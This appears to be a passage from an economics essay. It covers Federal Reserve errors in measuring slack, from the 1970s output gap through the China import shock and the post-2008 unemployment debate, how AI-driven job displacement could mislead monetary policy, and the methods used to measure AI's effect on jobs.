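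The figure of 4.4 points is less reliable than the algebra behind it. The formula describes an error that lasts until the economy has settled, but the actual error grew and then shrank. The result is also very sensitive to β. With β at 1.3 and γ unchanged, the formula would give more than 9 points. On the other hand, the formula leaves out how people learn from experience. In *The Decline of Activist Stabilization Policy* (2003), Orphanides and Williams argue that years of unexpectedly high inflation led people to expect more of it, which turned a fairly mild problem into a severe one.

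### Other explanations of the inflation

Kozicki and Tinsley doubt this account's assumption that the Fed believed the council's figures. They quote an FOMC economist who told the committee in November 1970 that the council's unemployment assumption "may well be too low." They also think the Fed probably judged slack by unemployment rather than by the output gap.

Kozicki and Tinsley used the inflation and unemployment forecasts prepared for FOMC meetings from 1966 to 1997 to infer the natural rate of unemployment that the Fed's staff assumed. A forecaster who expects inflation to hold steady when unemployment is 5 percent, and to fall when it is 6 percent, is implicitly assuming a natural rate of 5 percent. The model that fits the forecasts best implies that the staff underestimated the natural rate in the 1970s by about 1 percentage point, a third of the error that earlier research had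 suggested. A simpler model of inflation implies an error of about 2 points, and a model based on unemployment alone implies no systematic error.

Kozicki and Tinsley calculate, using conventional estimates of the natural rate from the time, that such errors would have made the Fed's interest rate 1 to 2 points too low. Orphanides's figures imply that it would have been almost 6 points too low at the worst moments. Much of the disagreement is about the output data. If the Fed judged slack by unemployment, the 5-point error in measured output would not have misled it. But the governor who argued for easing in August 1970 cited the gap between actual and potential output. The Fed probably used both measures, so its error in 1975 was probably smaller than 10 points. Most of these methods still show that it saw too much slack.

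The main rival explanation is that the Fed lacked resolve. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated β at 0.75 to 0.80 for the years before Volcker. A central bank with a β below 1 raises its interest rate by less than the increase in inflation, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which drives inflation up further. Orphanides's formula does not apply when β is below 1.

Orphanides replies that their estimate is low because they used revised data. In the 1970s, inflation tended to be high when the economy seemed to have a lot of slack, so the Fed raised its rate by less than it would have in response to the inflation alone. Revised data don't show the slack that the Fed believed in, so an economist who uses them attributes the low rates to indifference to inflation. When Orphanides left the output gap out of his own equation, his estimate of β fell from 1.64 to 0.94. This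 explanation is good only if the Fed believed in something like the official gap, which Kozicki and Tinsley question.

Others blame the mistaken theory that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. That theory may have influenced some policymakers, but Burns and Stein had already rejected it by the end of the 1960s. Oil also mattered, and Kozicki and Tinsley find that the staff underpredicted inflation most after the oil price shocks of 1973 and 1974. In their analysis, errors about the natural rate explain little of the change in forecast accuracy over the decade.

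Misjudging slack was probably necessary for inflation as bad as that of the 1970s, but not sufficient. Orphanides and Williams (2010), in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, concede that errors about the natural rate can't explain all of the inflation, even when combined with supply shocks such as higher oil prices. In their simulations, the high priority policymakers put on full employment also helps make inflation unstable. A Fed that cared mainly about prices could have done much less harm with the same mistaken estimates.

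### Whether gap estimates have improved

The Fed's staff now estimate potential output themselves and publish their figures after five years. *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Edge and Rudd, 2016) found that the staff's output gap estimates became more reliable after the mid-1990s. The 2012 working paper of the same title gives a typical revision of 0.7 percentage points for 1996 to 2006, compared with 2.8 points for 1980 to 1992. Purely statistical methods did not improve in the same way, so the staff's judgment probably helped. Edge and Rudd warned that the improvement might not last, because the United States had just been through a severe financial crisis.

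They were right to be careful. Quast and Wolters (2023) repeated the comparison in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, using the staff's estimates from December 2016, which include revisions made after the crisis. The typical revision for 1994 to 2006 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points. The staff made their largest revisions after recessions and sometimes changed figures that were two decades old.

Two other studies cover the recession of 2007 to 2009. *Time-varying uncertainty of the Federal Reserve's output gap estimate* (Berge, 2021) compared each staff estimate with the staff's revised estimate three years later. *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?* (Barbarino, Berge and colleagues, 2020) treated the estimates the staff made in 2013 as final.

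The last column of the table shows the typical revision divided by the standard deviation of the gap. A ratio of 1 means that revisions are typically as large as the gap's fluctuations.

| Study | Period | Typical revision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and Rudd | 1980–1992 | 2.8 points | 1.2 |
| Edge and Rudd | 1996–2006 | 0.7 points | 0.5 |
| Quast and Wolters | 1994–2006 | 1.3 points | 0.9 |
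| Barbarino and colleagues | 1998–2013 | 1.2 points | 0.5 |
| Berge | 1993–2011 | 1.0 points | 0.4 |

Quast and Wolters find almost the same typical revisions as Barbarino and colleagues, though they seem much more pessimistic. The ratios differ because the later period includes a deep recession, when the gap itself was very large. In both studies, an estimate of the current gap is usually wrong by about 1 point, which makes the Taylor rule's interest rate wrong by about half a point. These errors are much smaller than those of 1975, and the staff no longer tend to overstate slack.

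Central banks also need forecasts of the gap, because interest rates take time to work, and these are much less accurate than estimates of the current gap. Berge finds that forecasts two years ahead are typically revised by 2.4 points, slightly more than the gap's own standard deviation. In July 2008 the staff expected output to be 1.5 percent below potential in the second quarter of 2009. Three years later they put that gap at 7.7 percent. They then overestimated the gap for the second quarter of 2011, forecasting 7.3 percent and later cutting it to 4.2 percent. Estimates are also least stable shortly before recessions, when policymakers need them most.

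### Rules that respond to changes

If a central bank can't measure the output gap well, it can respond to it less. Orphanides reports simulations in which policymakers care equally about inflation and output. The best value of γ/(β − 1) falls from 0.84 with perfect information to 0.47 with errors like those of the 1980s and early 1990s. A bank that ignores the errors and uses 0.84 makes both inflation and output about 10 percent more variable.

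Orphanides and Williams propose a more radical change, a first-difference rule. Instead of calculating the right level of the interest rate, the central bank decides how much to change it. A simple version, where u is the unemployment rate and a and b are positive numbers, is:

change in i = a × (expected inflation − target) − b × (change in u)

A central bank that responds only to changes in unemployment does not need to estimate the natural rate. If unemployment rises from 5 to 5.5 percent, the change is half a percentage point whether the natural rate is 4 or 6 percent. This helps because errors in estimating the natural rate persist. Orphanides and Williams calculate that the correlation between one quarter's error and the next was 0.98 from 1965 to 2003, so nearly all of the error cancels when the bank uses only changes.

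The rule also prevents wrong beliefs about slack from causing lasting inflation like that of the 1970s. Once the economy settles, the interest rate and unemployment stop changing, and the equation then holds only if expected inflation equals the target. When Orphanides and Williams simulated the 1960s and 1970s with the shocks and misperceptions of the time, their rule produced results close to those of the calm years that began in the mid-1980s. They had the advantage, though, of designing and testing the rule in their own model, long after the events.

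The drawback is that the central bank ignores how many people are out of work. Suppose a recession raises unemployment from 5 to 9 percent and it then stays there, with inflation on target. The bank keeps the rate cuts it made while unemployment was rising, but makes no more. When unemployment falls to 8 percent, the bank has to raise its rate under the rule, although millions of people are still out of work. A rule based on changes is also sensitive to noise in the data. In the 1970s, the first figures for quarterly output growth were sometimes wrong by more than a percentage point. Unemployment is safer in this respect because agencies revise it much less.

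In the 1980s several economists, including Okun and James Tobin, preferred a target for the growth of total spending. This growth is roughly inflation plus output growth, so if spending grew at a target of 5 percent, a rise in output growth from 2 to 3 percent would lower inflation from 3 to 2 percent. The central bank would not need to know the level of potential output, but it would still have to guess how fast the economy can grow.

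### How AI could mislead a central bank

Suppose unemployment and its natural rate are both 4 percent, and inflation is at its 2 percent target. The Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 4 percent. AI then displaces about 1.7 million office workers, or 1 percent of the labor force, who can't do the available jobs. Unemployment and the natural rate both rise to 5 percent. There is no slack, so the right interest rate is still 4 percent.

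The Fed sees the rise in unemployment but still believes that the natural rate is 4 percent. With an Okun coefficient of 2, its mistake works out as follows:

- imagined excess unemployment = 5 − 4 = 1 point
- imagined output gap = −2 × 1 = −2 percent
- error in the interest rate = ½ × −2 = −1 point

The Fed sets its rate at 3 percent instead of 4. If it never corrected the mistake and kept following the Taylor rule, inflation would settle 2 points too high, at 4 percent. If it behaved as it did after 1979, when each point of imagined slack added about a third of a point to inflation, inflation would be about 0.7 points too high. The interest-rate error is proportional to the number of people displaced, so losing five million jobs could make the rate about 3 points too low.

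A first-difference rule would not prevent the initial mistake. The Fed would still cut its rate as unemployment rose from 4 to 5 percent, because the rule treats workers displaced by AI the same as workers laid off in a recession. But once inflation was above target, the rule would make the Fed keep raising its rate until inflation came back down.

AI could also cause the opposite error, leading the Fed to underestimate potential output. Suppose AI lets firms produce 2 percent more with the same workers, but spending and output do not change. Potential output is now 2 percent higher than the Fed believes, so the economy has slack that the Fed can't see. The Fed sets its rate at 4 percent when 3 percent would be right. By Okun's law, unemployment is about 1 point above the natural rate, and lower interest rates could get the additional unemployed workers back to work. But the Fed may see high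 unemployment alongside normal output and conclude that these workers are structurally unemployed. Some economists made a similar mistake after 2008, when they took cyclical unemployment for structural.

The Fed made a mild version of this mistake in the 1990s. Edge and Rudd find that its staff underestimated slack until about 1998, most likely because they were slow to recognize that productivity growth had picked up. Greenspan's confidence in the faster growth limited the damage.

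The arithmetic probably exaggerates this second danger, because it holds the balanced interest rate at 2 percent plus inflation. In standard models, including the one Kozicki and Tinsley use, that rate rises when people expect faster productivity growth. If AI raised it to 3 percent plus inflation, the Fed's 4 percent would be right for an economy without slack, and only the hidden slack would justify a lower rate. Persistent inflation in late 2026 and firms' heavy investment in AI also suggest that the economy has little unused capacity.

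Both changes could happen together. If displacement lowered potential output by 2 percent and higher productivity raised it by 2 percent, it would not change. A Fed that relied on output would correctly find no slack, but only because the two changes happened to cancel out. If it relied on unemployment instead, it would estimate a gap of −2 percent and cut interest rates. A widening difference between the two measures would therefore be an early sign that the natural rate of unemployment had changed.

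### Where the comparison with the 1970s fails

AI is unlikely to cause another 10-point error in the output gap. In the 1970s, the unnoticed productivity slowdown, the low estimate of the natural rate of unemployment and the errors in the output data all made slack look larger than it was. AI would probably raise productivity growth, and if this went unnoticed, slack would look smaller than it was. That would partly offset the error of counting displaced workers as slack.

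The Fed also starts from a different position than it did in the 1970s. Officials in the 1960s adopted 4 percent unemployment as a goal, and many people thought it should be lower. The Congressional Budget Office now updates its estimate of the natural rate regularly, and since 1979 the Fed has responded less strongly to the output gap. With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, there is little apparent slack to overestimate. Displacement also would not create false slack if the people affected retired or stopped looking for work.

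In other ways the comparison is too reassuring. Barbarino and colleagues find that models of the gap are steadier when they include unemployment. In their own model, adding unemployment to output lowers the ratio of revisions to the gap from 0.7 to 0.5. Unemployment helps because it has usually been a good guide to the business cycle. If AI caused lasting unemployment, these models would tend at first to classify it as slack, and their estimates could be steady but wrong.

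Inflation could also give a later warning than it did in 1973, when it rose even though the economy seemed to have plenty of slack. If AI reduced firms' costs and held prices down for a few years, the Fed could keep interest rates too low without seeing much inflation. It would then have to judge from labor market data whether an ordinary recovery would put the unemployed back to work.

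## Telling structural from cyclical unemployment

In the 1970s, officials misjudged unemployment partly because they were using an outdated estimate of its natural rate. Two later mistakes are more like the ones AI might cause. Most economists took about ten years to recognize how many factory jobs Chinese imports were eliminating in the 2000s. After 2008, some officials made the opposite mistake and classified much of the unemployment from a deep but ordinary slump as structural.

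### Factory jobs and Chinese imports

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American factories employed about 17.3 million people in 2000 and 13.9 million in 2007, before the financial crisis had cost many jobs. The monthly payroll survey showed the decline, but economists disagreed about its cause.

Factories were producing more per worker, exports had slumped and the country had just been through a recession, so imports did not look like the main cause of the factory job losses. Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, gave most weight to fast productivity growth in a November 2003 speech on the weak job market. Baily and Lawrence (2004), in *What Happened to the Great U.S. Job Machine?*, attributed only about 11 percent of the factory jobs lost since 2000 to trade, and blamed falling exports for those losses.

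Some analysts came closer to identifying structural job losses. Groshen and Potter (2003), two economists at the New York Fed, asked in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* whether industries that shrank in the 2001 recession grew again afterwards. Many did not, so Groshen and Potter concluded that the job losses were largely permanent. But an industry also keeps shrinking if the recovery is slow, and economists at the Chicago Fed soon disputed the result. In 2007 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to labor unions, estimated that the trade deficit with China had displaced 1.8 million jobs since 2001. Later academic estimates were close to this, but few academic economists accepted the institute's assumption that net imports replaced American production dollar for dollar.

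The study that changed most minds compared places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, measured how exposed each of 722 local labor markets was to Chinese competition:

exposure per worker = Σ (local share of the industry's US jobs × growth in Chinese imports) / local workers

The sum runs over all manufacturing industries. Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion. A town with 2 percent of the country's furniture jobs is assigned $200 million of that growth. If the town has 100,000 workers, its exposure from furniture is $2,000 per worker. A town of the same size whose main employers are a hospital and a university has nearly zero exposure.

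Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more furniture, which would help local factories. To remove this effect, the three economists used only the import growth they could predict from China's sales to other rich countries. They found that each extra $1,000 of exposure per worker lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. By their conservative estimate, Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

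Before 2001, Congress voted every year on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods low. If a vote had failed, tariffs would have risen by about 33 percentage points on average, but by much more in some industries than in others. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found that after permanent low tariffs removed this threat, employment fell most in the industries where tariffs would have risen most. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, included losses at suppliers and local businesses and estimated that competition from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

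### Dating the lag

| Study | Early version | Journal publication |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | August 2011 | October 2013 |
| Pierce and Schott | December 2012 | July 2016 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | August 2014 | January 2016 |

Autor and colleagues had a draft with their main result less than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and they released a working paper in May 2012. The result was not widely accepted until about 2016, so the detection lag was between 10 and 15 years. The lag is longer if counted from the 1990s, when Chinese imports were already rising.

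Slow data explain part of this delay. The comparison of places relied on a large Census Bureau survey for 2006 to 2008, which came out around the end of 2009. But Pierce and Schott needed only old tariff schedules and job counts by industry, so an economist with the same idea could have run a rough version by about 2005. The larger obstacle was that few economists expected to find much. They knew that imports could put people out of work, but assumed that workers would move to other industries or towns fairly quickly. Autor, Dorn and Hanson write in *The China shock* that China's rise challenged much of this received wisdom. As late as 2021, Autor and colleagues wrote that research had "only recently" connected trade shocks to the lasting harm that displaced workers suffer.

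Economists still disagree about how many factory jobs were lost to trade with China. Comparing towns shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but it can't detect effects that trade had on all towns equally, such as cheaper goods. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) instead used a model of the whole economy and attributed about 550,000 lost factory jobs to China between 2000 and 2007. The estimates by Autor and colleagues imply nearly a million for the same years.

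### Why national averages hid the losses

A million jobs over seven years is about 140,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of the labor force. Employers hired about 5 million people a month in those years, and national unemployment fell from 6.3 percent in mid-2003 to 4.4 percent in late 2006. Losses that small don't stand out in national figures, although they could include most of the factory jobs in a furniture town.

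Roughly seven in ten of the additional people without jobs in the exposed places were also not counted as unemployed. For each $1,000 of exposure, the unemployed share of the working-age population rose by about 0.2 percentage points, while the share neither working nor looking for work rose by about 0.55 percentage points. Autor and colleagues found that payments for disability, retirement and healthcare rose sharply in these places, which shows where some of these people went.

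Meanwhile, the housing boom created construction jobs. Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo argue in *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble* (2016) that these jobs hid much of the damage until 2007.

Imports also distorted the productivity figures that economists used to explain the job losses. Suppose a factory replaces a $10 American part with an identical Chinese one for $7. Statisticians should record a lower price, but their price indexes usually miss price drops that come from changing suppliers. The factory then appears to be making the same product from fewer parts, and its measured productivity rises. *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (Houseman et al., 2011) estimated that this added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to manufacturing's multifactor productivity growth. The distortion was small, but it made job losses caused by trade look more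 like the result of technology.

Job losses caused by AI could be harder to detect by comparing places. Furniture making was concentrated in a few towns, whereas nearly every city has bookkeepers, claims handlers and customer service staff. If all cities lose a similar share of jobs, comparing them shows little. Institutions would then have to rely mostly on comparing occupations or firms.

### The opposite mistake after 2008

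Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. The following August, Narayana Kocherlakota, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, pointed out in a speech that job openings had risen by about 20 percent in a year while unemployment had not fallen. He concluded that firms had jobs but could not find suitable workers, and that the Fed had no means of turning construction workers into manufacturing workers. He calculated that unemployment would have been about 6.5 percent instead of 9.5 if it had kept its old relationship to job openings. This implied that about 3 percentage points of unemployment were structural, or at least beyond the Fed's control.

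Kocherlakota voted twice against easing monetary policy in 2011. But in September 2012 he proposed keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent, as long as inflation stayed under control. By 2014 he was one of the committee's strongest supporters of easy money.

### Vacancies and unemployment

Kocherlakota was using the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment. In a recession, firms advertise fewer jobs and more people are out of work, so the economy moves along the curve. If firms and workers become worse at finding each other, unemployment is higher at every level of vacancies, and the curve shifts outward. Economists often take such a shift as a sign of structural unemployment.

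A simple model shows how this works. Measure unemployment and vacancies as shares of the labor force:

monthly hires = matching efficiency × √(unemployment × vacancies)

Unemployment is steady when the number of people hired equals the number who lose their jobs. The table gives the steady rates for four invented cases.

| Case | Vacancies | Workers losing jobs each month | Matching efficiency | Unemployment | Average search |
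|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 5.0% | 2.6 months |
| Weak spending | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 9.1% | 5.0 months |
| Worse matching | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.39 | 7.4% | 4.0 months |
| AI slows hiring | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 4.8% | 3.2 months |

When spending is weak, vacancies halve and unemployment nearly doubles, whereas worse matching raises unemployment without changing vacancies. Kocherlakota thought he saw roughly the second pattern.

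In the last case, firms that use AI stop replacing people who leave, so vacancies fall by a third, but fewer workers lose their jobs. Unemployment is slightly lower than in normal times. An economist who looked only at the Beveridge curve would see less unemployment than usual for so few vacancies, and might conclude that the labor market was working better than before. The only bad sign is that people who lose their jobs take longer to find another.

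AI could also produce a false alarm. If applicants use it to send hundreds of applications each, employers may need longer to find a suitable person. Matching would then get worse, and the Beveridge curve would shift outward, even if AI had not replaced anyone.

The Beveridge curve was an unreliable guide to structural unemployment even before AI. Diamond and Şahin (2014), in *Shifts in the Beveridge Curve*, found that outward shifts have been common in American recoveries since 1950 and did not reliably predict whether unemployment would end the recovery higher than before the recession. When the economy improves, vacancies respond faster than unemployment, which is enough to produce a temporary shift. After 2008, longer unemployment benefits probably also kept some people looking for work who would otherwise have given up.

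The pandemic caused another large shift. *Making Sense of Labor Market Indicators Amid Data Imperfections* (Brave, Crust and colleagues, 2026) finds that stronger demand for labor cannot account for the big rise in vacancies and quits after the pandemic, and gives a central role to labor supply and matching efficiency. It also estimates that labor demand and supply fell together from 2023 to 2025, which slowed job growth but raised unemployment only moderately. This slowdown could have happened without any contribution from AI.

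### Are the jobs and the job seekers in the same places?

A more direct test asks whether unemployed people are in the occupations that have vacancies. Şahin, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, built an index of the hires that an economy loses because they are not. In its simplest form:

mismatch = 1 − Σ √(share of vacancies × share of unemployed)

The sum runs over occupations, industries or regions. Suppose there are only two occupations, office work and care work. If each has half of the vacancies and half of the unemployed, the index is zero, and it stays at zero in a recession that affects both equally. Now suppose office work has 80 percent of the unemployed and 20 percent of the vacancies. The index is 1 − (√0.16 + √0.16), or 0.2, so the economy makes a fifth fewer hires than it could if job seekers were free to switch occupations.

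Şahin and colleagues found that mismatch across industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment, and that mismatch across regions explained almost none. Unemployment had risen by roughly 5 percentage points, so mismatch accounted for at most about 1.7 points, compared with the 3 points that Kocherlakota had suggested. Occupational mismatch explained a larger share of the rise for more educated workers, which is relevant to job losses caused by AI.

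This index would detect the displacement of claims handlers more easily than the Beveridge curve would, if enough of them appeared in the household survey. But it leaves out graduates seeking a first job, because they have no previous occupation. It would also miss displacement that affected all occupations proportionally. If every occupation lost a tenth of its vacancies and gained a tenth more job seekers, the shares would not change, and the index would stay at zero.

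Economists can also make the opposite error and mistake cyclical unemployment for structural unemployment. A recession hits construction harder than healthcare, so the mismatch between job seekers and vacancies rises for purely cyclical reasons. An economist who measured it in 2009 could easily have thought the imbalance was permanent.

Lazear and Spletzer (2012) addressed this problem in *The United States Labor Market*, a paper for the Fed's Jackson Hole conference. They found that mismatch rose during the recession and then fell at the same rate. They also measured how much of the rise in unemployment came from changes in the makeup of the labor force, such as more workers belonging to industries where unemployment is always high, and how much came from higher unemployment within each group. Changes in makeup explained very little. Unemployment had risen within almost every industry and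 every kind of worker, so they concluded that the rise was cyclical.

That reasoning works for a housing bust but is less reliable for AI. If AI replaced bookkeepers, unemployment would rise in construction, retail and healthcare, because firms in all three employ bookkeepers. The losses would look much like a mild recession in data sorted by industry, but would stand out in data sorted by occupation. An economist looking for AI displacement should give far more weight to the occupational figures, even though they are the weakest.

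### What the recovery showed

Unemployment fell below Kocherlakota's 6.5 percent in the spring of 2014, to 5 percent by the end of 2015 and to 3.5 percent in 2019. Inflation stayed below the Fed's 2 percent target for most of that time. If 3 points of the unemployment in 2010 had been structural, employers should have started bidding up wages and prices long before 2019.

Part of the improvement came from people leaving the labor force, many of them to retire. But by early 2020, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was slightly higher than at its 2007 peak. Most of the people who supposedly had the wrong skills, or others like them, had found work.

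The recovery shows that Fed officials had been too pessimistic about long-run unemployment. In January 2012 most of them put the long-run rate between 5.2 and 6 percent, but by December 2019 their median estimate was 4.1 percent. Some of the unemployment may still have been structural at first, since the recovery lasted about ten years, which gave people time to retrain and move.

Good evidence against the structural view was available by the late summer of 2012, about two years after Kocherlakota's speech. This was much faster than the recognition of the China shock, because economists were already debating the question, the slump was national, and they could settle most of the debate with one set of monthly figures. However, anyone who wanted to see unemployment fall below 5 percent before rejecting the structural view had to wait until 2016.

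### The Fed staff's new indicator

In August 2026 the Federal Reserve published *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*, a staff paper in which Cairó, Chung and colleagues introduce a new measure of slack, the Structural Labor Market Indicator. It is called "structural" because the economists derive it from a model of how households, firms and the central bank behave. It does not measure structural unemployment.

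In the model, people decide whether to look for work and for how many hours, firms pay to advertise jobs, and prices and wages adjust slowly. The economists feed it 14 data series that begin in 1987, including GDP, inflation, interest rates, unemployment, participation and vacancies. For each of nine labor market measures, they calculate what its value would be if prices and wages adjusted at once. The difference between the actual value and this one is a gap. They then combine the nine gaps into a single number, with weights that capture as much of their common movement as possible:

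indicator = Σ (weight × gap)

Zero means a neutral labor market and a negative number means slack. Participation has a weight of 0.67 and vacancies only 0.07, partly because the method gives larger weights to measures that vary little.

The indicator turned negative earlier than comparable measures ahead of the 2001 and 2008 recessions, and it recovered more slowly afterwards. Data from outside the labor market account for almost 19 percent of its variation. A version that uses only labor market data shows a tighter labor market in 2024 to 2026 than the full version. The same model estimates that output has been slightly below potential since 2024, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that it has been above. Both gaps are small, but they have opposite signs, so they would support moving interest rates in different directions.

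The indicator has a discouraging record in telling structural from cyclical unemployment. For much of 2010 to 2015, its 68 percent uncertainty range included zero, so it did not clearly show whether any slack was left, which economists were debating at the time. A version that uses no data from later quarters, as a policymaker must, has also tended to overstate tightness since 2015. That test appears to use revised data, so the indicator would probably have done somewhat worse with the figures as first published.

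AI displacement would be difficult to detect with the model, which assumes that unemployment returns to 4.3 percent in the long run and treats workers as interchangeable members of one large household. In the model, an unemployed truck driver can fill a vacancy for a nurse. Cairó and colleagues suggest adding skill mismatch in future work. Without it, the model would probably count displaced workers as slack while they kept looking for work, as the output gap models would. If they stopped looking, it might instead attribute their exit to a lower willingness to work, which is how it explains long declines in participation.

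Cairó and colleagues also explain that strong growth with low inflation and steady unemployment points to unused labor. An AI boom could produce the same combination while the unemployed lacked the skills for the available jobs. The model allows for changes in productivity, and a boom can leave usable labor idle, so the inference might still be right. The problem has not yet arisen, because inflation is high in late 2026.

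### People who stay unemployed

In the model of an economy where AI slows hiring, long searches for work are the only bad sign, and the American figures show something similar. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that 1.1 percent of the labor force had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks in September 2026, a rate that has barely changed since August 2025. But their share of the unemployed has grown since early 2023. In earlier decades that share rose after recessions, while this time it has risen without one.

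Long-term unemployment has risen most among midcareer workers with at least four years of college. Of the unemployed in this group, 29 percent have been looking for work for six months or more, up from 22 percent in 2018 and 2019. For older workers without four years of college, the share has fallen by 5 or 6 percentage points. AI displacement should look roughly like this, since AI threatens office work more than manual work.

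The simple model can reproduce the pattern. When firms in the model hire and fire less, unemployment falls from 5 to 4.8 percent, but the share of the unemployed who have searched for over six months rises from about 10 to 15 percent. Actual shares are much higher because some people find work far more slowly than others. The calculation does not assume that AI is the cause, and high interest rates, caution about the economy or overhiring by technology companies in 2021 could also lead firms to hire and fire less.

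Long-term unemployment was also misleading after the Great Recession. The long-term unemployed made up about 45 percent of all unemployed people in 2010, and many economists feared that they would never work again. By 2019 the share had fallen to about 20 percent. The current rise is better evidence of structural job loss, because there has been no recession to explain it and graduates are affected most. But Minneapolis Fed researchers note that graduates are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that people from AI-exposed occupations in particular were taking longer to find jobs.

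### What the Fed could do about it

Governor Lisa Cook spoke about AI again in Oakland on September 28, 2026. She saw limited evidence that AI was widely disrupting the labor market (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She was more concerned about inflation. She expected productivity gains to lower it modestly within a few years, but too late to offset the price pressure from building data centers.

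Cook also argued that the Fed should not try to fight price increases confined to products such as chips, computers and software, saying that its tools are "too blunt to target narrow sectors." The same limitation applies to jobs, because the Fed can't aim an interest rate cut at a single occupation, such as claims handlers.

AI could cause both structural and cyclical unemployment. Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh described three scenarios at the Fed's November conference. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) stresses that they were not forecasts. In the best one, growth is high and almost everyone has work. In another, growth is also high, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, as Rugaber reports, investors' returns disappoint, stock prices fall, and the economy slows. Unemployment then rises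 because spending is weak, and lower interest rates would help.

Economic growth should help tell the last two apart, since it stays high when AI displaces workers and drops when an investment boom collapses. Productivity may help less. Cook said in February that AI could take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity figures, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026).

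The two scenarios could also overlap. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that since the 1980s the American economy has lost most of its routine jobs during recessions, even though automation was continuous. Employers seem to postpone permanent cuts until business is bad. If they do the same with AI, a recession would bring temporary and permanent layoffs in the same months. Lower interest rates would be the right response to the temporary layoffs, but the Fed would learn how many were permanent only when employers started hiring again.

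## Tracing job losses to AI

Even if the Federal Reserve knew that a layoff was permanent, it would not know the cause. Economists have been trying to isolate AI's effect on jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Most check whether people whose work AI can do have fared worse since then than people whose work it can't.

### Scoring occupations

Nobody can observe which tasks each employer hands to AI, so economists give every occupation an exposure score. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI. Her team broke each occupation into its tasks and judged whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half. In the version that many later studies use, a task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and as half a task if someone would first have to build extra software around it:

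exposure = (tasks sped up by the model alone + ½ × tasks sped up with extra software) / all tasks

Suppose a claims handler has ten tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, such as drafting letters, and could do the same for another four if it were connected to the insurer's records. The other two, inspecting a flooded house and calming its owner, would take as long as before. The second four tasks count half, so the score is (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6. The paper, which Yank-Jacobs cites, estimates that 80 percent of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent at least half.

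A high score does not mean that a job will disappear. An insurer whose claims handlers work twice as fast could employ fewer of them, or it could settle claims sooner and win more customers. Other scores therefore measure what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by task and by whether people hand the task over or work on it with Claude's help. It is closer to actual practice but covers only one company's users.

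### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

The next step is a calculation called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group

Here is an invented example:

| Group | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young claims handlers | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10% |
| Young care workers | 100,000 | 105,000 | +5% |

The estimated effect is −10 − 5, or −15 percentage points. If the number of young claims handlers had kept pace with care workers, there would be 105,000 of them, and the actual figure is 14 percent below that. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a mild recession. An economist has to make several assumptions to attribute the rest to AI.

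The most important assumption is that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. If insurers had hired too many people in 2021 and would have cut 8 percent of their young claims handlers anyway, AI removed only 2 percent of the jobs, and the other 13 points of the estimate were not caused by AI.

The starting date also has to be right. If insurers stopped hiring before that date because they expected AI, the "before" figure will be too low and the estimate too small. If they stopped for some other reason, employment may keep falling after the date, and the economist will wrongly attribute those losses to AI.

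The method also assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose AI eliminates 10,000 claims jobs, all 10,000 people become care workers, and nothing else changes. Claims handling shrinks by 10 percent and care work grows by 10 percent, so the estimated effect is −20 percentage points even though nobody is out of work. If AI instead reduced hiring equally in both occupations, the estimate would be zero. The method can therefore measure how much worse exposed workers did than others, but not how many jobs the country lost. Economists had the same problem when they compared towns to measure the effect of Chinese imports.

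Finally, the scores have to reflect real differences in AI use. If half of the high-scoring employers have never bought an AI system, including their workers shrinks the estimated effect toward zero.

### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most influential use of this method. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The records include each worker's age and job title. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million employees. The study came out in August 2026, only about two months after the last month it covers.

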